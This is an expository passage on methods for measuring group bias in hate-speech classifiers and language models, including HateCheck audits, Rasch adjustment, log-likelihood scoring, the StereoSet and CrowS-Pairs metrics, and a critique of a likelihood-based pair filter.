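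Five trained annotators checked each sentence. When fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the team removed the sentence and all others from the same template. This removed 173 of 3,901 sentences but kept the number of sentences per group balanced. The pairs from the remaining templates are therefore symmetric in the judgement of nearly all the annotators. However, HateCheck leaves out the hardest cases. It does not test humour, for example, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful.

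HateCheck confirms that a classifier can treat groups equally and still make bad decisions. Perspective was about 80% accurate on the identity templates for every group, so comparing groups would show almost no difference. Yet Perspective correctly labelled only 3.8% of sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". It also flagged most sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

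### Excess errors within a template

In 2026, Wang and Song applied the same templates to four prompted models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

The simplest result is the share of hateful templates in which the verdict changes with the group. It ranged from 0.9% for MiniMax to 10.5% for Hy4, or from about 3 to 34 templates. This share doesn't reveal which group fares worse, so Wang and Song also computed an excess error for each group g:

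excess error(g) = average over templates t of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h].

The value of e is 1 if the model mislabels the sentence and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the versions about the other six groups. That template adds 1 to the total for women and subtracts one sixth from the total for each other group. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing to any total, because the wording rather than the group explains the error. The seven excess errors always sum to zero, so they only measure how well the classifier protects a group relative to the others.

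| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates whose verdict changes (%) | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Overall accuracy does not show these differences. MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap, while DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the second-largest gap. MiniMax made many of its errors on sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. Its 0.6-point gap for women is statistically indistinguishable from zero, unlike the other three figures.

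Wang and Song compared the reasons the models gave for their verdicts. They searched these for fixed phrases that referred to a protected group or that claimed the sentence was personal or did not target a group. When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, 56% to 73% of the reasons contained such a claim. When the models correctly labelled the same sentences about other groups, at most 7% did. For example, Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the version about trans people hate speech.

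Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of 30 templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16, and GLM in 4 of 6. The numbers are small, and a model's written reason may not reflect the computation that led to its verdict. Wang and Song treat the reasons as the models' stated standards, which still matter where moderators read the reasons.

With HateCheck's definition in the prompt, the excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. For Hy4 and DeepSeek, the 95% confidence intervals for the change range from a fall of about four points to a rise of half a point, so the definition may have helped somewhat.

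Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model missed 13 sentences that it had caught without the definition, and it gave the omission of immigration status as a reason. A developer who adds a definition to a prompt should therefore run the test again for every group.

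### Why raw differences between groups mislead

The audit also shows how much a raw comparison can exaggerate differences between groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck includes such sentences only for some groups. In the templates that all groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), and at most five false alarms can account for it.

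Flagging reclaimed slurs is still a problem for the people who use them, but it points to a weakness in how the model handles reclaimed language. Equalising the scores for ordinary mentions of the groups would not address that weakness.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a larger raw difference for dedicated detectors on text written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 sentences about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. One of the wrongly flagged sentences began "Gay people are awesome". The examples suggest that the word "gay" triggers the detectors, as Dixon and colleagues had found years earlier. To confirm this, someone would have to put other groups into the same sentences, because texts about different groups may also differ in their other words.

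### Separating the rater from the comment

Real comments often have no natural counterpart about another group. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) adjust statistically for differences between comments instead of swapping words. They use Rasch measurement theory, which psychologists developed to separate, for example, an exam's difficulty from the test-takers' ability.

Their data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol gave 5,990 of the comments to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each answer, they modelled the odds that a rater picks one option rather than the next milder one:

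log odds = θ − δ − α − τ − β.

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is how hard the question is to endorse: a comment has to be much worse to count as a call for genocide than as an insult.
- α is the rater's general severity. In this model, a severe rater is one who needs more evidence before calling something hateful.
- τ is the threshold between the two answer options.
- β is the adjustment for one rater and one target group.

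Suppose a classifier gives comments about Muslims higher hatefulness ratings than comments about gay people. The gap might arise only because the sampled comments about Muslims are more hateful. The Rasch model accounts for this through θ, which Sachdeva and Boudol fixed at the values they had estimated from human ratings. It accounts for the classifier's general tendency to rate comments as hateful through α, and β captures any remaining tendency specific to the target group. If the exponential of β is 0.8 (an illustrative value), the odds that the classifier picks the more hateful option are 1.25 times what the other terms predict.

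Nine models and 14 target groups give 126 such adjustments, and 82 of them were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce only about 13 significant results, even at the study's loosest threshold of 10%. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to do so less readily than expected and the less capable ones more readily.

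Statistically significant effects can be small, and with nearly 54,000 rated comments across the nine models, even small effects become detectable. Czarnowska and colleagues found statistically significant differences between nationalities in two sentiment classifiers, even though nationality was the attribute with the least measured bias.

The method also depends on the human ratings. If people as a group underrate hostility towards gay people, a model that rates it correctly will appear to overrate it. The adjustment β therefore measures how a model departs from the human scale, but not whether the humans or the model should change. Wang and Song's excess error doesn't require a human scale, because it compares identical sentences, but it does depend on the benchmark's labels.

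### What the outputs leave open

Using a CTF gap, an excess error or a Rasch adjustment requires first deciding whether the classifier should treat the groups alike in a given case. Garg and colleagues used a rule of thumb to decide this, and Röttger and colleagues used annotators and left out disputed cases. Dorner and colleagues warn against using their own survey labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications, partly because the participants disagreed so much. Running the classifier more cannot settle whether it should treat the groups alike, because that only shows what the classifier does.

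The outputs also don't show why a classifier treats two sentences differently. The classifier may have been trained on too few harmless sentences about a group, it may apply a narrower definition of hate speech to one group, or its design may not capture the relevant feature of the language. Each cause needs a different remedy. Adding harmless examples would help in the first case but would do little for a model that classifies abuse of women as personal rather than as hate speech.

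Equal outputs are also ambiguous. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which swaps demographic details in a study of susceptibility to misinformation, cautions that a changed answer need not come from a stereotype and that a low rate of changed answers doesn't guarantee fairness. A model can infer a group from other details. A hate speech classifier that ignores the word "Muslim" may still react to "mosque", which stays in place when the tester swaps only the identity term.

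A classifier can perform equally well on real comments about two groups and still fail on swapped ones. Garg and colleagues describe two groups that appear in entirely different contexts. A classifier could label every real comment about them correctly but give wrong answers when a tester moves one group into the other's contexts. Whether that failure matters depends on whether people would ever write the swapped sentence. An output test counts "speak Latina", a faulty swap in Bauer and colleagues' Dutch data, like any other sentence, although a classifier may score it differently just because nobody writes it.

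## Computing and reading a log-likelihood difference

To compute a log-likelihood difference, the tester needs a pair of sentences and a language model whose token probabilities are accessible, but no classifier. With a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the steps are:

1. Split each sentence into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
2. Put a start marker in front of the first token.
3. Run the model on each sentence and read off the log-probability of every token that actually occurs.
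4. Add these numbers up, leaving out the marker.
5. Subtract one sentence's total from the other's.

The start marker is easy to overlook, but without one GPT-2 has nothing from which to predict the first word. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) adds one for this reason. The formula that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues printed in 2020 numbers the tokens from zero but starts the sum at one, so, taken literally, it skips the first word. It would leave out the identity term in "Muslims live next door" but count it in "My neighbours are Muslims".

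### Splitting the difference in two

Let a stand for the words before the identity term, g for the term and b for the words after it. The log-likelihood of the sentence is then

log P(a, g, b) = log P(a) + log P(g | a) + log P(b | a, g).

The opening words are the same in both sentences of a pair, so log P(a) cancels when the tester subtracts. Two components remain:

- term component: log P(g | a) − log P(g′ | a)
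- remainder component: log P(b | a, g) − log P(b | a, g′)

The term component compares how probable the two terms are after the same opening words. It partly reflects word frequency, since a model gives a common word a higher probability than a rare one in almost any context. The remainder component compares how probable the later words are after each term. Only this component shows how well those words fit each group.

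Take the sentence "[GROUP] should go back to their country", with illustrative log-likelihoods for two groups.

| | Moroccans | Germans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term | −11.2 | −9.9 | −1.3 |
| "should go back to their country" | −14.0 | −16.5 | 2.5 |
| Whole sentence | −25.2 | −26.4 | 1.2 |

"Germans" is 3.7 times as probable as "Moroccans" at the start of a sentence, perhaps only because it is the more common word. The rest of the sentence is 12 times as probable after "Moroccans" as after "Germans", so the whole sentence is 3.3 times as probable with "Moroccans".

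If −16.5 were −15.0 instead, the rest of the sentence would still fit Moroccans better, by a factor of 2.7, but the total for Germans would rise to −24.9, making the sentence about Germans more probable. A tester who looked only at the totals would conclude that the model associates the demand with Germans, and a likelihood filter that compares totals would accept the swap from "Moroccans" to "Germans". If the tester forgot the start marker, the scores would be −14.0 for Moroccans and −15.0 for Germans, reversing the result.

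The split also depends on where the term appears in the sentence. In "Nobody here wants any more [GROUP]", all the informative words come before the term. The term component then reflects both how well the term fits the preceding words and how common it is, and the remainder component covers only the full stop. A remainder component near zero therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacks an association.

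Word frequency can easily matter at this scale. *Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) counted words in three billion tokens of Wikipedia articles and books and found "Americans" 116,064 times and "immigrants" 53,054 times. If a model's probabilities followed these counts exactly, "Americans" would start with a log-likelihood advantage of 0.8. The effect is probably strongest at the beginning of a sentence, where the model has no context. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigned a log-probability of −7.7 to "San" and −0.9 to the "Francisco" that followed it.

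### Long words, long sentences and averages

Kaneko and Bollegala give the example of a tokenizer splitting "hispanic" into "his" and "panic". A left-to-right model handles this correctly by adding the log-probability of "his" to that of "panic" given "his", which gives the log-probability of the whole word. But each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, so replacing "women" with "people who use wheelchairs" will usually make a sentence less probable, whatever the model associates with either group.

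A common remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) did this with GPT-2 to avoid penalising words that the tokenizer splits. But averaging can favour these words instead. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Moroccans" into three pieces and keeps every other word whole, so that the sentence about Moroccans has nine tokens and the one about Germans has seven. If both had a total of −25.2, their averages would be −2.8 and −3.6, and the sentence about Moroccans would look much more natural. This can happen because the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict from the earlier ones, so they hardly lower the total, but each adds a full token to the divisor.

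Sentence length causes a similar problem. Salazar and colleagues found that GPT-2's negative log-likelihood per token falls over the course of a sentence, as the model gets more context. A longer sentence averages the improbable first word over more tokens, so it tends to have a higher average log-likelihood. Translation systems often divide the log-likelihood by a penalty that grows with roughly the 0.6th power of the length, and Salazar and colleagues suspect that this works because later tokens are easier to predict. Length matters little for pairs that differ in one short word, but more for pairs that a language model has rewritten, because their lengths can differ considerably.

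### Correcting for frequency

The simplest correction is to score only the words that the two sentences share, leaving out the identity term. In the example this gives −14.0 for Moroccans and −16.5 or −15.0 for Germans, so the sentence about Moroccans scores higher in both cases. In a left-to-right model, though, the identity term affects only the probabilities of the words after it.

Another option is to subtract the term's baseline probability. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, explain a version that Kurita and colleagues developed in 2019 for models that fill in blanks. The tester asks how probable "he" is in "___ is a programmer", then blanks out "programmer" as well and asks again. The association is

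log P("he" | "___ is a programmer") − log P("he" | "___ is a ___").

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in the sentence about the programmer, and 0.45 and 0.3 when the occupation is missing. The raw log-likelihood difference between the pronouns is log 3, or about 1.1. After the correction, "he" scores 0.29 and "she" −0.41, a difference of 0.7. The other 0.4 is the difference between the pronouns when the occupation is missing.

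In theory the two corrections are equivalent. By Bayes' rule, a group's name raises the probability of the rest of a sentence by the same factor as the rest raises the probability of the name. For a model with one consistent set of probabilities, scoring the shared words would therefore give the same difference as subtracting the baseline. Models that fill in blanks aren't guaranteed to have such a set, so the results can differ. The baseline method also requires templates that stay grammatical for every term, which is hard in languages with grammatical gender. Puttick and colleagues have stopped using full sentences for now and instead put the two words side by side.

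As a further check, *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) adds control pairs to existing datasets. One test pair compares "women" and "men" in a sentence saying that they don't know how to drive, and its control pair compares them in a sentence saying that they do. If a model favours "women" by 0.8 in both pairs (again an illustrative number), the preference has nothing to do with driving skills. With only the original pair, a tester would have counted it as a stereotype.

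Distortions caused by synonyms are harder to remove. Kauf and Ivanova mention that "computer" loses probability to "laptop" because a writer could use either. Likewise, "gay people" loses probability to "homosexuals" and other names for the same group. Subtracting a baseline helps only if these other names take the same share of probability in the neutral sentence as in the tested one.

### Pseudo-log-likelihood

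BERT and similar models don't work from left to right. Their developers hide some of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to fill the gaps from the words on both sides. These masked models have no direct way of computing the probability of a sentence. Salazar and colleagues studied a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester makes one copy of the sentence for each token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

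PLL(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | all other tokens of x).

For "San Francisco", the masked model RoBERTa assigned a log-probability of −0.006 to "San" given "Francisco" and −1.000 to "Francisco" given "San". The total is −1.006, compared with −8.693 for GPT-2. Each word is easy to predict from the other, so RoBERTa's score doesn't reflect how rarely people mention the city. A pseudo-log-likelihood therefore measures how well the words in a sentence fit together, not the logarithm of the sentence's probability. This fit is often closer to what a tester wants to measure. On a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one faulty sentence, the smaller version of BERT scored the acceptable sentence higher in 84.2% of pairs, compared with 82.6% for GPT-2, which has three times the capacity.

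The method fails for words split into several tokens. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". If the tester hides only "so", the model can easily predict it from the other two pieces, and a rare word gets an excellent score. Kauf and Ivanova solve this by also hiding the later pieces of the word, so that the model predicts the word from left to right while still using the rest of the sentence.

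The comparison of the two versions used 782 pairs of short sentences in which BERT's tokenizer had split about a fifth of the words. Under the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher, though one would expect them to score lower. The corrected method restored the expected pattern, and its scores agreed much better with GPT-2's. In tests of bias, the error probably raises the scores of sentences that name small groups, because the names of these groups are often rare and tokenizers tend to split rare words.

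### From differences to a percentage

Researchers measure a language model's associations by combining the log-likelihood differences from many sentence pairs. American crowd workers wrote the two best-known collections of pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which differ in the part of the sentence they vary.

StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes its description, so its items are not strictly counterfactual pairs. One item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). For masked models, Nadeem and colleagues scored the word in the gap, averaging over its tokens if it had several.

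Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, keep the description and change the group, as in "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". They score only the shared words ("ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend"), hiding one at a time and always leaving the names and pronouns visible:

score(x) = Σ over shared words u of log P(u | all other words of x).

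This adapts the frequency correction described above to pseudo-log-likelihood. Nangia and colleagues limited their study to masked models because they knew of no practical way to condition a left-to-right model on all the words that differ, which can appear anywhere in a sentence. According to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), researchers now also use the pairs to test left-to-right models, with ordinary log-probabilities.

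The final result on both datasets is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyping sentence scores higher. For StereoSet, this is the average of the percentages for its 321 target terms. On the 1,508 pairs of CrowS-Pairs, the percentage was 60.5% for BERT, 64.1% for RoBERTa and 67.0% for ALBERT.

The argument for treating 50% as unbiased is that a model that has learned no stereotypes should favour the stereotyping sentence no more often than the other one. Nangia and colleagues call 50% the ideal score for a model without American stereotypes, and Nadeem and colleagues describe it as an equal number of choices in each direction.

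### What 50% leaves out

Chance also produces 50%. Nadeem and colleagues therefore added the unrelated options, which show whether a model can tell sense from nonsense. The smaller version of RoBERTa had a nearly perfect stereotype score of 50.5 on their test set, but it ranked the meaningful option above the meaningless one only 68.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its neutrality may simply reflect weak language modelling. They combine the language modelling score (lms) and the stereotype score (ss) into one figure:

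icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) ÷ 50.

A perfect model would have an overall score of 100 and a random one 50. The smallest GPT-2 scored 73.0 overall, with a language modelling score of 83.6 and a stereotype score of 56.4. A larger GPT-2 had a better language modelling score (88.3) but was more stereotyped (60.1), so its overall score was lower, at 70.5.

Counting also discards the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 5. A model could reach 50% by treating all groups almost identically, or by strongly favouring the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly disfavouring it in the other half. Nangia and colleagues said that an unbiased model should also have differences clustered tightly around zero.

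The percentage is imprecise when there are few pairs. For 1,508 independent pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 2.5 points, so the three overall results are clearly above 50%. CrowS-Pairs has only 60 pairs about disability, so the margin there is almost 13 points. BERT's 61.7% in that category is compatible with no preference, while ALBERT's 81.7% is not.

For some sentences, an even split would be odd. In StereoSet, a chef's food can be "delicious" or "disgusting", and an ideal model is supposed to assign both the same probability. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem. Nangia and colleagues mention a pair in which a rider, called DeShawn in one sentence and Hunter in the other, clutches the reins after seeing members of the Ku Klux Klan. A model that assigns the DeShawn sentence a higher probability may have learned about the Klan's history rather than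 a prejudice.

### Does frequency still get in?

Kaneko and Bollegala argue that word frequency affects both scores. They hid every word of the CrowS-Pairs sentences and had the models predict all the words, so the content could not influence the predictions. If word frequency had no influence, the result should be close to 50%. The table separates stereotypes about advantaged groups, such as the stereotype that chief executives are men, from stereotypes about disadvantaged groups. It also gives the usual CrowS-Pairs score and the alternative that Kaneko and Bollegala propose.

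| Share of pairs in which the stereotyping sentence scores higher (%) | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words hidden, advantaged groups | 54.1 | 65.1 | 55.1 |
| All words hidden, disadvantaged groups | 47.4 | 37.1 | 45.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 58.6 | 65.5 | 60.4 |
| No words hidden | 52.9 | 62.4 | 53.3 |

The names of advantaged groups are more common in the training text, so sentences that contain them score higher even when the model is given no content. This is good evidence against scores that include the group's name, but weaker evidence against CrowS-Pairs, which doesn't score the name.

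Kaneko and Bollegala's main example has the same weakness. It compares a sentence saying that immigrants are only good at jobs with little human contact with the same sentence about Americans. BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores were −33.84 for immigrants and −31.72 for Americans, and Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the higher score to the frequency of the word "Americans". But the gap is 2.1, and the ratio of the two words' counts would explain only 0.8 of it even if the score included the group names.

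In their alternative, the model sees the complete sentence and has to reproduce each word from its internal representation, which loses some of the information. The score is the average log-probability of the words. It was better than the older scores at matching human judgements of which pairs were biased, and it showed less bias in all three models. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) defends hiding words, arguing that masked models learn by predicting hidden words, so a measure of their biases should test them on that task. BERT looks clearly biased by one method and close to neutral by the other.

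### Faults in the pairs

All of these scores depend on the sentences being sound. Nangia and colleagues drew 100 examples from each dataset and asked five new annotators about each. A majority accepted 80% of the examples from CrowS-Pairs and 62% of those from StereoSet. They also found 23 pairs in their own data that fail to isolate the stereotype, such as "Women are not hunters" and "Men are hunters", where the group and the claim both change.

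In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues reported significant problems with noise and reliability in CrowS-Pairs. The dataset's developers accepted the criticism, and a notice in the *CrowS-Pairs* repository warns that the problems are serious enough that the data "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. Researchers have continued to use both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on the two together but cautions that a model with no measurable bias on them may still be biased. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as foundational.

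Even the examples Nangia and colleagues chose to print contain faults. One pair contrasts "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" with "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". The second sentence is ungrammatical and also changes "perfumes" to "perfume". The example for disability compares mentally ill people with white people, so it swaps a disability for a race.

Such faults can bias the percentage as well as add noise. If a fifth of the pairs were pure chance, they would pull the percentage towards 50, and BERT's 60.5% would correspond to about 63% on the sound pairs. Editing mistakes are likely to raise it. The crowd workers first wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed the group. In 85.5% of pairs the original expresses a stereotype, so a mistake like "the Canada" is usually in the less stereotyping sentence and makes it less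 probable. The more stereotyping sentence may then score higher only because its English is correct.

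## Using likelihood to choose which pairs a fair classifier must treat alike

Garg and colleagues ended their study by calling for better ways to recognise asymmetric pairs. Their rule, which demands equal outputs only for non-toxic comments, excludes many of these pairs but not all. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues find that this rule admits every swap in a harmless post, including those that make no sense, and none in a hateful post, so it does little for groups that appear mostly in hateful posts. They instead filter pairs using likelihoods from a language model, which works for both kinds of post.

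The team released the method in a 2020 preprint and revised it in a 2021 paper with a stronger classifier and more comparisons. They kept the filter but changed their view of what counts as a good result on stereotyped sentences.

### From a list of terms to a training penalty

The method has four steps:

1. Find the identity term in a post and replace it with each of the other terms on a list of 77.
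2. Compute the log-likelihood of every version with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.
3. Keep a swapped version x′ of the post x only if P(x) ≤ P(x′).
4. Train the classifier with logit pairing, which penalises unequal logits, on the kept pairs only.

The team started from Dixon and colleagues' list of terms and extended it with WordNet, a database of related words. The extended list includes religions, nationalities, ages and political labels such as "communist", but also words that hardly name groups, such as "ashen", "deafen" and "paralyze". The printed list has 76 entries, two of which appear twice. Elsewhere the team mentions 64 swapped versions per post, so it may not have used every term.

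### How often a post gives its group away

Before training any classifier, the team tested whether GPT-2 can identify which group a post is about. They took 15 million posts from Gab, a far-right social network, and kept the roughly 2 million English posts that mention exactly one identity term. They used GPT-2 to score each post and versions with the identity term swapped for another, then recorded where the original ranked. A high rank means that few other terms fit the sentence as well, which they treat as a sign of stereotyped content.

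The original term ranked first in 2.9% of posts and, according to the preprint, in the top tenth in 13.9%. If the order were random, a term would rank first in 1.3% of posts if each post had 77 versions, or 1.5% if each had 65, and in the top tenth in 10%. The original therefore ranked first about twice as often as it would by chance, in about 58,000 posts rather than 26,000 to 31,000.

The signal is real but weak, and some of it has little to do with stereotypes. The terms' average ranks varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 15.33. The standard deviation would be 18.8 if the 65 terms ranked in the same order in every sentence, and close to zero if the choice of term made no difference. Word frequency is a simpler explanation for most of the variation than the team's conclusion that Gab's users stereotype some groups more than others.

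GPT-2's rankings reflect the kind of group a sentence is about. When the original ranked in the top tenth, 72.46% of the terms above it came from the same social category.

The filter is also fairly permissive. At least one swap passes in 97% of the Gab posts, and at least six pass in 86%. When Bauer and colleagues applied the same rule to 2,649 Dutch posts, 49,104 swaps passed, about 22% of those possible.

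The 2021 paper gives four example posts in which every swap lowered the likelihood. Two of them stereotype the group they name. One claims that women lie about rape, and the other accuses communists of wanting to get rid of God. In the remaining two, the swapped term names the supposed victim. One uses a slur to accuse black people of stealing land from whites, and the other alleges an Islamist conspiracy to deny Jews their land. Replacing "Whites" in the post containing the slur makes it less probable, but the slur remains and the post is still hateful. By the definition of a symmetric pair, the filter should have kept that swap. A high rank shows that a term suits its context, but the post may be just as hateful with a different term.

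### The human checks

The team checked GPT-2's rankings against human judgement in two tests. In one, they took 500 posts in which GPT-2 had ranked the original term first, blanked out the term, and asked three annotators to pick it from four random choices. The annotators were right 74.88% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

This confirms that the posts contain clues to the missing word. But the team reports no comparison with posts in which the original ranked low, so the test doesn't show that the top-ranked posts differ from the others in this respect. Some clues may also be purely grammatical. If the blank needs a plural noun and the choices are "women", "deaf", "taoist" and "younger", a reader can pick "women" without knowing a stereotype.

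The other test is closer to the filter's purpose. For each of 250 posts, annotators saw two swapped versions and chose the one that better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the original. They agreed with GPT-2's choice in 63.07% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error for this sample is about six percentage points.

The annotators agreed with one another much more than with GPT-2. Their Fleiss's kappa was 70.81, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. If the two possible answers were equally common, two annotators would give the same answer about 85% of the time at this score. People often shared a judgement that GPT-2's likelihoods did not reflect, so unanswerable questions can't explain the low agreement with GPT-2.

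Annotators also compared two swaps with each other, whereas the filter compares each swap with the original. One swap can be better than another even if both change the label, or if neither does. No one checked directly how many of the kept pairs deserve the same label.

The paper's authors did the annotation themselves. They explain that experts label hate speech more reliably than novices, and that none of them had seen the sampled posts before. Knowing the hypothesis probably mattered less in the fill-in-the-blank test, which has a correct answer, than in the comparison of two swaps, where they were judging their own method by a criterion that included likelihood. But it may have encouraged them to pick the most stereotyped group in the fill-in-the-blank test.

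### Seven classifiers compared

For the main experiment, the team trained BERT classifiers on two datasets. The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,557 posts, 2,254 of them hateful. The other contains 10,944 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 1,196 of them hateful. The team compared the likelihood filter with an untreated classifier, with masking (hiding the identity terms) and with four other ways of choosing pairs for logit pairing. All the logit-pairing methods used the same penalty weight, λ = 0.2.

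They measured the CTF gap on two sets of sentences. The neutral set has 3,200 template sentences from Dixon and colleagues, such as "You are a [adjective] [group]". For the stereotyped set, they replaced the group in sentences from StereoSet with every term on their list, which gave 25,565 sentences, probably from only 330 to 400 originals. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, and higher is better.

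| Method | Gab: F1 | Gab: gap, stereotyped | Gab: gap, neutral | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: gap, stereotyped | Stormfront: gap, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 73.30 | 2.22 | 1.99 | 78.52 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Masking | 71.24 | 1.78 | 1.99 | 70.91 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Pairing within a social category | 62.10 | 0.97 | 2.24 | 80.31 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Pairing with random words | 66.45 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 80.62 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
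| Pairing with the ten terms most similar in meaning | 68.50 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 79.28 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Pairing all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.02 | 0.76 | 1.98 | 77.62 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Pairing with the likelihood filter | 73.31 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 81.99 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The likelihood filter had the highest F1 and the smallest gaps on both datasets. On Gab, it more than halved the neutral gap without lowering F1. On Stormfront, F1 rose by 3.5 points, which the team attributes to removing implausible sentences.

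The row for random words makes that explanation less certain. In this control, the team replaced the identity term with arbitrary words, most of which would make poor sentences, yet F1 on Stormfront rose by 2.1 points. The penalty may have kept the classifier from relying too much on any single word. On Gab, however, random words lowered F1 by almost seven points, so the choice of pairs clearly matters there.

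A further test used 500 presumably harmless *New York Times* articles for each identity term. The team measured the standard deviation of false-alarm rates across terms. For the classifiers trained on Gab, it fell from 6.6 to 2.4 with the filter and to 2.7 with random words. For those trained on Stormfront, it fell from 11.5 to 2.0 with the filter and to 1.6 with random words. The filter reduced the variation, but hardly more than the random-word control did.

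Using one value of λ for every method could favour the methods that value suits. The team chose 0.2 after looking at results for several values. They report that at other values the filter also did better than both pairing within a category and pairing all swaps of non-hateful posts, which gives the comparison some support.

It isn't entirely clear how the team calculated the gaps. The main text defines them as differences in logits, but the appendix describes them as the average cosine similarity of the logits. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and a higher value would mean more equal treatment. Since the table contains values up to 2.24 and the team treats lower values as better, the appendix's description must be wrong.

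### An error in the masking results

The masking figures are suspect. Masking the identity terms gives the classifier the same input for both sentences of a pair, so its gap should be zero or close to it, as Garg and colleagues found when they hid the terms. In the 2021 table, however, masking changes the gap only for stereotyped pairs on Gab. The other three gaps stay the same to two decimal places: 1.99 for neutral pairs on Gab, and 0.96 and 1.16 on Stormfront.

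Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the F1 figures show that the masked and unmasked classifiers are different. Someone may have copied the numbers from the row above or run the wrong classifier. The 2020 preprint supports this suspicion, because masking removed most of the gap in a similar comparison on Stormfront with a recurrent network, an older kind of classifier.

| Method, Stormfront, 2020 | F1 | Gap, stereotyped | Gap, neutral |
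|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated network | 53.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Masking | 50.63 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pairing within a social category | 46.83 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Pairing all swaps of non-hateful posts | 46.76 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Pairing with the likelihood filter | 49.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In this table, masking has nearly the same gaps as the filter and a slightly higher F1. Every remedy lowers F1, and the filter lowers it by 3.8 points.

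If the masking gaps in the 2021 table are wrong, the claim that the filter produces the smallest gaps is probably wrong too, since masking would do at least as well. The filter would still have an F1 advantage of 2.1 points on Gab and 11.1 on Stormfront. This may be the better argument for it, because a classifier can reach a gap of zero by ignoring groups altogether, and the filter is meant to avoid that where the group matters.

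### Two opposite readings of the same gap

In 2020, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues expected a fair classifier to have a larger gap on the stereotyped pairs, because all these pairs are asymmetric and a classifier that respects asymmetry should treat the two sentences in each pair differently. But the filtered classifier's gap was 0.04 on both sets. The team acknowledged that the method had not increased the gap on stereotyped pairs, and explained this partly by noting that stereotypes aren't always hateful.

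In 2021, they expected a fair classifier to have a smaller gap on the same kind of pair and presented the filter's low figures of 0.75 and 0.42 as an improvement. They argue that a fair model should ignore the swapped versions of stereotyped sentences. But the filter only exempts such pairs from the penalty during training. The exemption allows a gap of any size, so it gives no reason to expect a small one.

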